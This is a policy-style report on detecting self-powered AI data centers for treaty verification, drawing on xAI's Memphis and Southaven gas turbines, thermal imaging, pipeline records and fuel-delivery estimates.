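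Inefficient generators hardly change this calculation. Suppose an efficient plant burns 7 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour and gas costs $3.25 per million Btu. The reference cluster's fuel would then cost about $26 million a year. A plant 30 percent less efficient would add about $11 million, less than three days' rent. Rent isn't profit, because the owner also has to pay for the chips, which cost far more than the power plant. But that expense is another reason not to leave the chips idle. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a company selling access to its own AI models can earn $100 billion per GW a year, enough to pay for the plant in about 20 days. That is almost nine times what Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius, so the estimate is best treated as optimistic.

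Training also suits on-site power because it can tolerate interruptions. Developers save a model's progress at regular intervals, so they only have to repeat some work after an outage, whereas a service that answers users' questions goes down. Thomas thinks this helps explain why so many of the largest self-powered sites are for companies such as OpenAI that do a lot of training. The training clusters an agreement would most need to find are therefore also well suited to running without the grid.

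Permission can also be easier to get. Developers can build these plants without approval from a utility or grid operator, as Business Report's *Data centers need power now. Natural gas is filling the gap* points out. A 2025 Ohio law created a 45-day approval process for behind-the-meter plants, with no public notice or hearing. A faster process leaves fewer public documents, even when a developer chooses it only to start earning sooner.

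### The main projects and their grid connections

Nearly every large AI company is now involved in on-site power. By mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed leases for more than 10 GW of behind-the-meter power, and Microsoft signed for more than 5 GW in roughly the first eight months of the year. Cleanview's October update describes Anthropic as having gone from an insignificant buyer in June to one of the largest. The table lists the main projects outside Memphis.

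| Site | Tenant | On-site plant | Progress | Grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | About 1 GW of gas turbines | 360 MW completed in January 2026 | Full connection expected, with turbines as backup |
| Stargate Frontier, Texas | OpenAI, through Oracle | 2,582 MW of gas engines | Under construction | Off-grid |
| Stargate Jupiter, New Mexico | OpenAI, through Oracle | 2,450 MW of fuel cells | Delayed by permit and pipeline problems | Own microgrid, later connection unclear |
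| New Albany, Ohio | Meta | 400 MW of gas turbines and engines | Due by the third quarter of 2026 | Off-grid |
| Bowling Green, Ohio | Meta | 350 MW of gas turbines | Due in mid-2027 | Islanded at first, later connection likely |
| El Paso, Texas | Meta | 366 MW of gas engines | Under construction | Off-grid for five years, then possibly connected |
| Goodnight, Texas | Google | About 930 MW of gas turbines | Permitted | Off-grid |
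| Anthropic's main Texas campus | Anthropic | Over 1.5 GW | Planned | Off-grid |
| Sterling, Virginia | Vantage (developer) | 132 MW of gas turbines | Running since September 2025 | Expected later |

Frontier's 1,400 MW of computing equipment alone equals nearly eleven reference clusters. Texas approved Frontier's full gas plant in November 2026, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. An earlier permit had covered only 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. By mid-2026, Google had confirmed its partnership with Crusoe, the developer at Goodnight, but had not publicly committed to buying the gas plant's output. On-site power can come into use quickly. By June, Meta was using modular turbines to run servers in temporary tents at its Ohio sites, according to Krawczyk's *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won’t fix the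 problem*.

"Off-grid" in the table describes a site's supply when it opens. Meta's Bowling Green plant will start off-grid, but it is a few hundred feet from a large utility substation. Meta has also told local officials that it will pay for substations and transmission lines, so Thomas expects the plant to connect eventually.

Counts of off-grid sites vary for the same reason. In July 2026 BloombergNEF counted only one off-grid data center built so far, xAI's Colossus 2, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*. By then, Vantage's site in Virginia was also getting all its power from its own turbines, but it plans to join the grid. The local utility knew about the project because it had told Vantage it would have to wait many years for a connection.

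### How much more may follow

Forecasters expect on-site power to grow but disagree on how fast. In June, Cleanview estimated that it would reach 5 GW by the end of 2027 if many projects are late, and 13 GW if every project with a signed tenant is on time. Enverus expects on-site plants to serve about 36 percent of the data center capacity added in the United States from 2026 to 2030. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect them to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028.

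The orders SemiAnalysis reports are hard to reconcile with the Enverus forecast. At Enverus's ratio of generators to demand, 22.5 GW of demand would need about 28 GW of generators by 2030, but manufacturers already have orders for 75 GW. Either buyers will cancel or delay much of what they ordered, or Enverus has underestimated growth. Holbrook and colleagues themselves warn of shortages of gas supply, electrical equipment and skilled workers, and they report that buyers are already reselling turbines from failed projects.

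BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in a year. If that remains the limit, data centers will need 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035 to meet BloombergNEF's main forecast. Faster grid connections would reduce that need. BloombergNEF expects most data centers to have a grid connection eventually, but it warns that some "temporary" plants may keep running.

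Politics could also slow construction. After the November 2026 elections, nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had promised or already imposed a pause on new data centers. Those states hold 41 percent of planned US capacity, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa said she had no power to stop data centers that already held permits. By then, Texas had permitted about 26 GW of on-site gas power for data centers, more than six times the amount running nationwide.

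### Self-supply outside the United States

Public counts show little self-supply outside the United States. BloombergNEF's November total includes 16 GW in the rest of the world. Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers* reports similar figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), with about 180 GW of gas plants planned for data centers in the United States, 11 GW in Canada and 4 GW in other countries.

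American projects may dominate the total partly because they are easy to find. BloombergNEF relies on permits, news and company announcements, so it will count few projects in countries that publish little of this information, even if those countries build many.

Britain's finance minister, John Healey, has approved temporary fossil-fuel "bridge" plants near data centers that are waiting for a grid connection, according to Refresher's *Hrozba pro klima* (2026), a Czech account of Guardian reporting. Ireland instead requires data centers to bring new generation onto the grid to offset their demand. BloombergNEF expects the Irish rules to encourage new gas plants, although developers must then match 80 percent of their annual demand with additional renewable energy. Because those plants connect to the grid, the grid operator should have records of them. Neither BloombergNEF's summary of the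 rules nor the IEA's figures show how many Irish data centers instead take gas directly for their own generators.

The data are weakest for China, which would be an essential party to any serious agreement on AI. The IEA expects coal to supply about half of the electricity used by Chinese data centers by 2030, but that forecast doesn't distinguish between coal power from the grid and coal power supplied directly by dedicated plants. Counts of gas plants would miss dedicated coal, wind and solar plants. The IEA's 4 GW figure can't be used to estimate self-supply in the Gulf states, because it combines many countries. The low totals outside North America are therefore poor evidence that self-supply is rare there.

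### A missing grid record as evidence

When xAI brought mobile turbines to Memphis in 2024, it was unusual for a large data center to generate its own power. An inspector who found another one doing so might reasonably have asked why its owner was avoiding the utility. By late 2026, a data center that generated its own power was probably doing so because the utility could not supply it soon enough.

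The more honest sites run off-grid, the less a missing grid record helps to identify a violator. Suppose a country has 200 large AI sites, one of which breaks an agreement and runs off-grid. If only one honest site is also off-grid, looking for missing grid records narrows the search from 200 sites to two. If a fifth of the honest sites are off-grid, about 40 sites remain, even though the violator has done nothing more to hide.

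Legitimate sites can also start up with little attention. According to Cleanview's October update, one of the largest behind-the-meter projects operating in the United States had recently begun running with almost no media coverage. Cleanview already had it in its tracker, where entries include the plant's location, air permit, generating units and satellite images. If an off-grid site also lacked a permit, a fuel supplier and a known equipment order, it would be much harder to attribute its lack of a grid connection to a slow utility.

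## How xAI's turbines at Memphis and Southaven were found and counted

xAI's two power plants near Memphis are the best-documented case of outsiders measuring the on-site power of an AI data center. xAI built them for speed, but it ran dozens of gas turbines without air permits and announced little about them, so environmental groups and journalists counted the machines from the air. They also obtained emails between xAI's consultant and a state regulator, which make it possible to check the counts.

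### Colossus 1 and its 35 turbines

In June 2024 the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, announced that xAI would build what it called the world's largest supercomputer in the city. The supercomputer, Colossus 1, began operating in July. According to Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, the facility had a reported capacity of 150 MW but a grid connection of only 8 MW. Gas turbines on trailers made up most of the difference.

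A monitor who relied on the utility's files would have badly underestimated the site. At the reference cluster's 1.3 kW per chip, 8 MW can power about 6,000 H100s. Colossus 1 probably had about 100,000 chips, since Musk announced in October 2024 that its capacity would double, and xAI was then adding another 100,000. The grid connection grew to 150 MW that November. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federally owned power company, later approved another 150 MW.

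The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law group, told the Shelby County Health Department in August 2024 that it believed xAI had 18 turbines on site without a permit. The department issues air permits in Memphis. In spring 2025 SELC published photographs that Steve Jones had taken on a flight with SouthWings, an organization of volunteer pilots. The photographs showed 35 turbines, and SELC put their combined capacity at 421 MW, about as much as a TVA gas plant in nearby Brownsville. Thermal images then showed at least 33 of the 35 running, according to Oil & Gas Watch, a news site that follows the industry.

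In January 2025 an xAI affiliate applied for a permit covering only 15 turbines, so a regulator who relied on the application would have missed 20 of the 35.

SELC's 421 MW is a good estimate of what the turbines could produce, but not of what the data center used. Together with the grid connection, they could have supplied about 570 MW to a site that was growing from 150 MW to roughly 300 MW. xAI needed spare machines and some extra capacity to handle swings in load during training, and a turbine can be hot without running at full output. The count therefore sets an upper limit on the site's consumption.

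The county granted the permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, when aerial images still showed 24 on site. xAI removed the rest after the NAACP, a civil rights organization represented by SELC, threatened to sue. In December the county's air pollution board upheld the permit six to one. The Tri-State Defender reported that more than 30 temporary turbines had earlier helped power the site under a 364-day rule.

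In May 2026 xAI agreed to give Anthropic access to 300 MW of computing capacity at Colossus 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026). Neither a turbine count nor a meter reading could have revealed the change of user.

### A data center in Tennessee with its power plant in Mississippi

xAI bought the site for its second data center, Colossus 2, in March 2025. It is in Whitehaven, a neighborhood in the south of Memphis. The NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) traces what happened next. In May the local utility announced that it had discussed up to 1.1 GW of grid power with xAI but had received no final request. This was an early public sign of the cluster's size, and it came from a utility, even though xAI went on to generate the power itself.

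In July 2025 MZX Tech, an xAI subsidiary, bought land in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from Colossus 2, which is across the state line in Memphis. Gas turbines in Southaven supply the data center with electricity, so no single regulator has records of the whole project. The Memphis air permits show no power plant for Colossus 2, and Mississippi's show a power plant with no data center beside it, owned by an unfamiliar company. Even Oil & Gas Watch describes Colossus 2 as being in Southaven.

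On July 25, xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) that it would bring in portable turbines while it waited for a permit to build a permanent plant. It did not give their number, model or capacity. Four days later, MDEQ agreed that the turbines needed no permit as long as each stayed on its trailer and left within twelve months. The first arrived on August 1.

MDEQ then asked for details, and Trinity Consultants, which represents xAI, supplied them by email. The NAACP's lawyers obtained the emails through public records requests and compared them with images of the site. The table combines their evidence with later counts.

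| Date | Evidence | Temporary turbines at Southaven | Seen running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | Consultant's email | 3 | |
| October 31, 2025 | Aerial photograph and thermal image | 18 | At least 9 |
| Late January 2026 | Thermal drone footage | 27 | 15 |
| February 9, 2026 | Overhead image | 27 | |
| Early May 2026 | Plaintiffs' court filing | 33 | |
| Later in May 2026 | Updated count | 46 | |
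| Mid-July 2026 | Emails obtained by journalists | 57 | |
| July 2026 | State regulator's count | 69 | |

The images and the emails agreed closely. In September the consultant told MDEQ to expect 18 turbines, and the October photograph showed 18. In December the consultant reported that nine more were on their way, and the February image showed 27. Because the two sources were independent, the match is good evidence that both were right.

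Capacity was harder to establish, because a photograph can show which turbine model is on a trailer but not which rating applies to it. The consultant first put the 18 turbines at 400.5 MW, and later put the same machines at no less than 354 MW. The NAACP's figure of at least 495 MW for the 27 turbines is based on the consultant's later ratings. At the earlier ratings, they would total 566 MW.

The thermal image from October allows a rough estimate of the load. The NAACP's notice identifies five of the hot units as SMT-130s, which have round exhaust stacks, and four as TM2500s, which have rectangular ones. At the consultant's higher ratings of 16.5 and 25 MW, those nine could produce about 180 MW, enough for 140,000 H100s, excluding cooling. All 18 turbines could have powered 308,000, so counting only the hot ones cuts the estimate by more than half. The actual load could have been higher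 if more than nine were running, or lower if some were below full output.

### How drone footage separated running turbines from idle ones

The Southaven plant is hard to see from the road. *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* (Gaffney, 2026) describes black fabric covering the fence and a line of trees behind it, though the exhaust stacks rise above both. In late January 2026, Evan Simon of Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, filmed the site with a thermal camera on a drone.

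A turbine looks much the same in an ordinary aerial photo whether or not it is running, but a thermal camera can show the difference because it records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. Simple-cycle turbines like these release their exhaust without using its heat to make more power, so a running unit's stack is far hotter than its surroundings and appears bright, while an idle unit is close to air temperature. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the 27 turbines were running, and that several experts analyzed the images.

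Floodlight also obtained public records showing that xAI had used at least 18 of the turbines since November. The two figures are compatible because the records covered about three months and the footage covered a single visit, when a few of the 18 may have been on standby or under repair. Checking whether a site has the steady load of an AI cluster would take repeated visits, because one flight shows the site at only one time.

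The footage also helps check Musk's claims. On January 17 he posted that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster. If the 15 running turbines were of average size for the site, they could produce about 275 MW, and all 27 about half a gigawatt. BloombergNEF counts Colossus 2 as off-grid, so unless it had another large source of power, it was using much less than a gigawatt when Simon filmed it. An inspector could use thermal images in the same way to test an operator's declaration.

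### From 27 turbines to 69

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026, alleging that they were running at least 27 turbines without the permits that the Clean Air Act requires. On May 6 (Mitchell Williams, *Citizen Suit Enforcement/Clean Air Act*, 2026), the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines while the case continued. By then, its lawyers had counted 33 turbines.

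The six new turbines were among the largest on site. *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, a statement from Earthjustice, the law group representing the NAACP with SELC, puts the plant's potential nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions at 2,508 tons a year. Earthjustice had estimated about 1,700 tons for the first 27 turbines. The number of turbines had grown by 22 percent and potential emissions by almost half, so counting turbines alone understated the expansion.

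In mid-2026 Cleanview put xAI's two sites at 1,498 MW. If the 15 turbines remaining at Colossus 1 were rated at 16.5 MW each, they would account for about 250 MW of that, leaving about 1,250 MW at Southaven. Gaffney puts Southaven's capacity in July at about 1,775 MW, more than three times the NAACP's figure for February.

The public learned about much of this growth from paperwork. According to Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*, published on July 14, emails from the consultant showed that xAI had installed 59 turbines for Colossus 2, including 57 in Southaven. The company had publicly acknowledged only the 27 it had in January. Mississippi's regulators counted 69 at Southaven in July. On July 28 Representative Frank Pallone, a senior Democrat on energy policy, wrote to Musk about 60 turbines and asked for a tour and details of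 the sites' power consumption.

These counts differ mainly because the plant was growing quickly. Trailer-mounted turbines can arrive within weeks, and Southaven had more than twice as many in July as the NAACP's lawyers had counted in early May. An image that was accurate when taken may therefore miss half the turbines two months later.

On July 30, two days before the first turbines reached their twelve-month limit, xAI announced an agreement with MDEQ on a timetable for removing all 69. *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the work should be finished by 2027. MDEQ let some of the turbines run for another five months. In October, the news report *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) still gave the total as 69. Anyone who can photograph the site will be able to check whether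 the turbines have been removed.

The replacement for the temporary turbines is a permanent plant of 41 turbines. Mississippi's permit board approved the plant unanimously on March 10 (Rozier, 2026). It confirmed the decision in November after a two-day hearing (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The permit never covered the temporary turbines, so from March onward the public file would therefore have listed the 41 turbines xAI was allowed to build, but none of the temporary ones it was already running.

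### Why the lawsuit matters for public records

Under MDEQ's exemption, xAI did not have to apply for a permit for the temporary turbines or monitor their emissions as a permit would require, and the state held no public hearing on them. The NAACP's lawyers point out that nobody could confirm the consultant's emission rates from public documents. The information MDEQ did have was in its correspondence, which outsiders could read only after requesting it.

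The dispute is over whether a turbine on a trailer counts as mobile. In a January 15, 2026 rule, EPA said that even temporary turbines need permits if their emissions exceed the legal thresholds. It warned that an exemption "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all". MDEQ replied that the rule left the decision to the states. EPA has since told Reuters that it is considering treating portable units more flexibly.

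On October 30 Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under the federal rules Mississippi has adopted, and that MDEQ's letter does not bind the court, according to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026). The ruling lets the case proceed but does not find that xAI broke the law. Brown had not yet ruled on the injunction at the start of November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026).

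The Justice Department has tried to end the lawsuit. It intervened in June, arguing that restricting the turbines could harm national security because the military uses Grok, the AI model that xAI trains at Colossus 2. Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the case but could not terminate it. Four days later, the department filed a claim against the NAACP asserting a right to terminate the case, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026). On November 30, it asked the court for permission to appeal, according to *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026).

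The department's position suggests how a government might treat a cluster it considers a military asset, though the department has not tried to conceal the turbines. Under an international agreement, that same government would be responsible for giving inspectors access. The outcome also affects what future developers must disclose. If the NAACP wins, companies in Mississippi would have to apply for a permit before installing turbines like these, which would create a public record months earlier. If EPA instead exempts portable units, more plants could start as Southaven did.

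### Why a known site is easier to monitor than a hidden one

The people who counted the turbines already knew where to look, because a business association had announced Colossus 1 and Musk had promoted Colossus 2 on X. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. A monitor could learn more about the cluster from SpaceX's investor prospectus than from any photograph of the turbines, because the prospectus stated that the next phase of Colossus 2 would add at least 220,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and over 400 MW.

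The neighbors knew about the plant too. Residents told Reuters they hear the turbines around the clock, and one told Floodlight she first learned of xAI's arrival when black fences went up across the street. SELC and the NAACP had fought xAI over Colossus 1 for a year before the first turbine reached Southaven. An xAI manager had also said publicly that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus 1.

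American law and practice also gave them access. Pilots and drone operators could film the site, public records laws gave outsiders the regulator's emails, and the Clean Air Act allows private groups to sue. A country hiding a cluster could close the airspace, keep the paperwork secret and prevent its citizens from suing. Foreign governments could still use satellites, but they would first have to pick the site out from other industrial sites with gas turbines. At Southaven, they would also have had to connect the turbines to a building in another state.

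The Memphis evidence suggests that once a site is known or suspected, outsiders can accurately count its generators, tell which ones are running and put a rough upper limit on its computing, all without electricity records. It is only weak evidence that outsiders could find an AI cluster whose owner wanted to hide it, because nobody had to do that at Memphis or Southaven.

xAI's own project contains a small example of the difficulty. Two of the 59 turbines in the emails that Reuters obtained were not at Southaven but at another site. Reuters knew that they existed, who had installed them and which data center they were for, but could not determine where they were.

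## Fuel deliveries and pipelines

The two xAI turbines that Reuters could not find still need fuel deliveries. Most data centers that generate their own power depend on the gas network, which has its own contracts, meters and regulators. The network's records can partly replace the missing electricity meter readings, because a plant's gas use gives an estimate of the power it produces.

### How much gas the reference cluster needs

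The estimate depends on the plant's efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that it turns into electricity. Small simple-cycle turbines typically reach about 35 percent. To supply the reference cluster's 130 MW, they would have to burn fuel at a rate of 371 MW (130 ÷ 0.35). Over a day, that is 8,900 megawatt-hours of fuel, or 30,400 million Btu. US pipeline gas contains about 1,037 Btu per cubic foot, so the cluster would need about 29 million cubic feet of gas a day (MMcf/d). In one line:

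gas (MMcf/d) = power (MW) × 24 × 3.412 / (efficiency × 1,037)

The factor 3.412 converts megawatt-hours to millions of Btu. Cooling and power losses would raise the figure to between 31 and 49 MMcf/d, using Pilz and Heim's range for the whole site. More efficient equipment would use less gas for the same 130 MW: piston engines at 40 percent efficiency would need 26 MMcf/d, and fuel cells at 50 percent would need about 21. Manufacturers usually leave out the heat carried off by water vapor in the exhaust when they state efficiency, but gas companies bill for it, so an engine advertised at 44 percent is closer to 40 percent on the basis used here.

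S&P Global reports that Energy Transfer, a large pipeline company, has agreed to deliver 150 million cubic feet of gas a day to Nexus Hubbard, an AI campus in Central Texas, starting at the end of 2026. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that this much gas would run about 750 MW of the piston engines on order. Energy Transfer has also agreed to supply up to 450,000 million Btu a day to a CloudBurst AI campus in the same region if CloudBurst secures a customer, according to BIC Magazine's *Energy Transfer, CloudBurst sign agreement for natural gas supply*. Project Jupiter, an AI campus in New Mexico, is waiting for a pipeline that could carry 400,000 million Btu a day to its fuel cells.

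| Site | Gas supply | Planned generation | Generation inferred at 35% efficiency | Gas per 130 MW planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus Hubbard | 150 MMcf/d | 750 MW | 665 MW | 26 MMcf/d |
| CloudBurst | 434 MMcf/d | 1,200 MW | 1,920 MW | 47 MMcf/d |
| Project Jupiter | 386 MMcf/d | 2,450 MW | 1,710 MW | 20 MMcf/d |

The 750 MW figure for Hubbard almost exactly matches the estimate for piston engines, but this is weak confirmation because Holbrook and colleagues probably derived their figure from the contract. The match mostly shows that they assumed a similar efficiency. CloudBurst's contract allows for 60 percent more gas than the planned plant would burn at 35 percent efficiency, perhaps to leave room for growth. A monitor who assumed that the campus would use all the contracted gas would greatly overestimate its computing.

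The amount of power that Project Jupiter's gas pipeline can support depends on the generating equipment. The developers first planned gas turbines, and the advocacy group Public Citizen put the plant's capacity at nearly 3,000 MW in a filing. At 35 percent efficiency, the pipeline could have supplied only about 1,710 MW of turbines at once, so the gas supply set a tighter upper limit on power than the turbines' capacity did. The developers then switched to fuel cells, which could produce about 2,450 MW from the same gas. Both pipeline-based limits are well above the 1,300 MW of computing equipment that Holbrook and colleagues expect there.

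### Fuel by truck

A site without a pipeline can get its fuel by truck. The table shows how many truckloads the reference cluster would need, and how many would supply a first 10 MW, enough for about 7,700 H100s. It assumes 35 percent efficiency for gas and 40 percent for diesel.

| Fuel | Typical load | Truckloads a day at 130 MW | Truckloads a day at 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquefied natural gas | 10,000–12,000 gallons | 30–36 | About 3 |
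| Compressed natural gas | 0.35–0.5 MMcf | 60–85 | 5–7 |
| Diesel | 7,500–9,000 gallons | 22–26 | About 2 |

Liquefied gas contains about 85,000 Btu per gallon, so the full cluster would use nearly 360,000 gallons a day. A trailer would have to arrive every 40 to 48 minutes, day and night. Many of the small American plants that fill such trailers make around 100,000 gallons a day, so the cluster would need the entire output of three or four such plants. Diesel contains more energy per gallon, about 137,000 Btu, but the cluster would still need 194,000 gallons a day.

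Trucks are a practical way to supply fuel when a site is starting up. According to Holbrook and colleagues, companies that sell power to data centers will truck in compressed gas, an arrangement called a "virtual pipeline", while they wait for permits and a real pipeline. A few trailers a day would attract little attention on an industrial road. But trucks could hardly replace the pipeline at Project Jupiter. Matching that pipeline's full capacity would take about 470 trailers of liquefied gas a day, or one every three minutes.

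A long training run would be just as conspicuous. Running the reference cluster at full power for ninety days would take about 2,700 to 3,200 trailers of liquefied gas. Storage tanks could spread out the deliveries but wouldn't reduce the total, and the tanks are easy to see from above.

Short training runs need much less fuel. The reference cluster would need 360 megawatt-hours to exceed the draft treaty's training limit, which it could generate from about 22,000 gallons of diesel, or three tanker loads. Many data centers already store at least a day's diesel for their backup generators, and a day's supply for this cluster would be almost nine times what the run needs. Monitoring fuel deliveries could therefore reveal a cluster that trains for months, but not one that exceeds the limit using stored fuel.

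### The records of an interstate pipeline

A gas-fired cluster that runs for months will almost always need a pipeline. In the United States, an interstate pipeline company generally needs FERC authorization to extend its system, and the application can reveal a lot about the customer.

Transwestern, which belongs to Energy Transfer, applied in January 2026 to build the Green Chile pipeline to Project Jupiter, for example. FERC published the pipeline's length (17.77 miles), diameter (24 inches), estimated cost ($60.2 million) and daily capacity in the Federal Register (2026), along with the customer, Green Chile Ventures, LLC, and the purpose, generating electricity for an AI data center. Many public officials had signed nondisclosure agreements about the campus, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026), but the pipeline application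 was public.

A monitor could also use such applications to search for sites. FERC's *Major Pipeline Projects Pending* gives the state, length and capacity of each proposed line. A short line with a large capacity usually serves one big customer, so a monitor could use the list to quickly find places worth investigating.

Building a pipeline also leaves physical signs. FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) describes two meter stations, one where Green Chile would take gas from an existing pipeline and one where it would deliver the gas to the customer. To bury a 24-inch pipe, crews usually clear a strip 75 to 100 feet wide, which is visible in free satellite images and can remain so for years in a desert.

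An analyst who sees one cleared strip and assumes it holds one pipe could badly underestimate the gas supply. For example, Energy Transfer plans a second branch line, Red Chile, only 50 feet from Green Chile, according to KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026).

The transport contract is more precise. Holbrook and colleagues explain that a firm contract, which guarantees the customer space in the pipeline, sets a maximum daily quantity and the points where gas enters and leaves. Federal rules require interstate pipelines to publish the customer's name, quantity and delivery points for each firm contract. Pipelines must also post each delivery point's design capacity and scheduled volume, and update the volume whenever they schedule gas.

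If Transwestern builds Green Chile, outsiders should therefore be able to follow Project Jupiter's gas supply from a website. If the pipeline scheduled 200,000 million Btu a day for the campus, fuel cells at 50 percent efficiency would produce about 1,220 MW. An analyst who didn't know about the fuel cells and assumed turbines at 35 percent efficiency would infer 855 MW.

Scheduled volumes are limited evidence of how much gas a plant burns, because they are plans for a day's deliveries rather than meter readings, and some gas can stay in the pipe for later use. They could show a campus starting up, growing or shutting down over several days, but not the rapid swings of a training run. A plant may also have a backup pipeline or stored fuel, so a monitor watching one delivery point could miss some of the fuel the plant uses.

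The Green Chile pipeline had no gas to schedule in late 2026. Transwestern had hoped to use a fast procedure that lets a company build if nobody objects in time. FERC staff objected in April because Transwestern had not supplied a finding from the state's historic preservation office, so the proposal went into a full review. New Mexico's land commissioner twice refused to let the pipeline cross state land. The federal Bureau of Land Management approved a route across about 16 miles of federal land after a 14-day review, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *BLM approves Green Chile gas pipeline for New Mexico data center*.

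FERC's staff later concluded that the pipeline would have no significant environmental effects, and 12 other states urged FERC to approve it, as WWNR's *McCuskey Leads 12-State Coalition Supporting New Mexico Pipeline Project* reports. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, objected that the staff had ignored the data center's emissions. In his filing, quoted in KANW's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review of proposed Project Jupiter* (2026), he argued that the pipeline "has no reason to exist other than to provide fuel for Project Jupiter". His statement is useful to a monitor because it links the pipeline's whole capacity to one AI campus.

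In November, FERC announced approvals for five gas projects, listed in BIC Magazine's *FERC approves Sabine Pass LNG expansion, four other natural gas projects*, but the Green Chile pipeline was not among them. On November 18, KRWG still counted the pipeline delay, water rights and the air permit among Project Jupiter's biggest hurdles. Transwestern's target for the pipeline is February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May and enough for the full plant in mid-2028. The buildings are going up without power, so a satellite image of a finished data hall would be poor evidence that its computers were running.

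### Why Texas pipelines leave fewer records

A pipeline that stays within Texas can avoid most of this process. Holbrook and colleagues report that, apart from federal permits for water crossings, its builder answers only to the Texas Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator. Developers in Texas are increasingly building their own pipelines.

| Evidence | Interstate pipeline | Texas intrastate pipeline |
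|---|---|---|
| Application | FERC, with a public file | Railroad Commission, usually with much less detail |
| Environmental review | Usually part of FERC's decision | Generally only where a federal permit requires one |
| Customer and contract volume | Public for firm contracts | Usually private unless a company announces them |
| Scheduled daily flow | Posted online | No general duty to post it |
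| Corridor and meter station | Visible during construction | Visible during construction |

In 2008, FERC tried to close the gap in flow data by ordering large intrastate pipelines to post their scheduled flows as well. The Texas Pipeline Association sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2011.

Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene, filed by itself for a 16-inch pipeline to the power plant there. Thomas counts 360 MW of turbines at the site as operating, so some gas must be reaching the plant. At full output and 35 percent efficiency, those turbines would need about 81 MMcf/d. Neither Thomas nor Holbrook and colleagues report whether the gas comes through Crusoe's pipeline or whether that pipeline is finished.

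The diameter roughly indicates how much gas such a pipeline could carry. At the same length and pressure, capacity rises with about the 2.5th power of the diameter. A 16-inch version of Green Chile would carry about 36 percent as much as the 24-inch one, or 140 MMcf/d, enough for about 620 MW of turbines. By the same rule, a pipe 8 or 9 inches wide could supply the reference cluster, and it would need a narrower corridor. A shorter pipe or a higher pressure would allow more gas through, so an outsider who knew only the diameter could misjudge the capacity by a wide margin.

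Much of what outsiders know about Texas gas supplies comes from companies with a reason to publicize them. Energy Transfer's co-chief executive announced the Hubbard contract, and the company also announced its contract with CloudBurst. Trailblazer Infrastructure, the developer of a site at Sweetwater, included $120 million for a 31-mile pipeline extension in a plan for local tax financing. A developer who wanted secrecy could avoid announcements and pay for the pipeline without public financing.

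Land is harder to acquire quietly. The developer of a purely private pipeline can't force landowners to sell access, so it has to reach an agreement with each of them, and one refusal can change the route. These agreements usually leave records at the county office. Every landowner along the route also knows about the pipeline, though not necessarily what it is for.

### Telling an AI cluster from other gas users

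Even a complete record of gas deliveries would show only that something at the site burns a lot of gas. For example, FERC's list of pending pipelines includes a 1.6-mile line in Kansas with a capacity of 123 MMcf/d, more than four times what the reference cluster needs. It would serve an ordinary power plant owned by the utility Evergy. Without the project's name, the line would look much like one supplying an AI campus.

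Steady gas consumption helps distinguish a data center from most gas-fired power plants that serve the grid, because those burn more when demand is high. It doesn't distinguish a data center from a chemical plant, which also runs steadily. A large ammonia plant may use about 100 MMcf/d as a raw material and fuel, over three times as much as the reference cluster. If a developer built the cluster beside an ammonia plant and shared its pipeline, the additional gas could look like an expansion of the ammonia plant. National statistics would not reveal the cluster, because its 29 MMcf/d is about 0.03 percent of US gas consumption.

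A cluster in a gas-producing region could be even harder to notice. Thomas finds that on-site plants concentrate near large gas fields, where fuel is cheap and pipelines are plentiful. Drilling sites, processing plants and compressor stations already burn gas there, and a producer could supply a nearby cluster directly, without the gas entering an interstate pipeline. Legitimate data centers also have good reason to build in these places, so the location is weak evidence of the owner's motives.

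Some sites don't need a major new pipeline. S&P Global reports that One Gas, a gas utility, will deliver 20 MMcf/d to an Oklahoma data center for its main power supply, using capacity it already has in the area. At 35 percent efficiency, that gas could produce about 89 MW, enough to run 68,000 H100s, not counting power for cooling. A search only for new pipeline corridors would probably miss this site, although the utility would have a contract and a gas meter.

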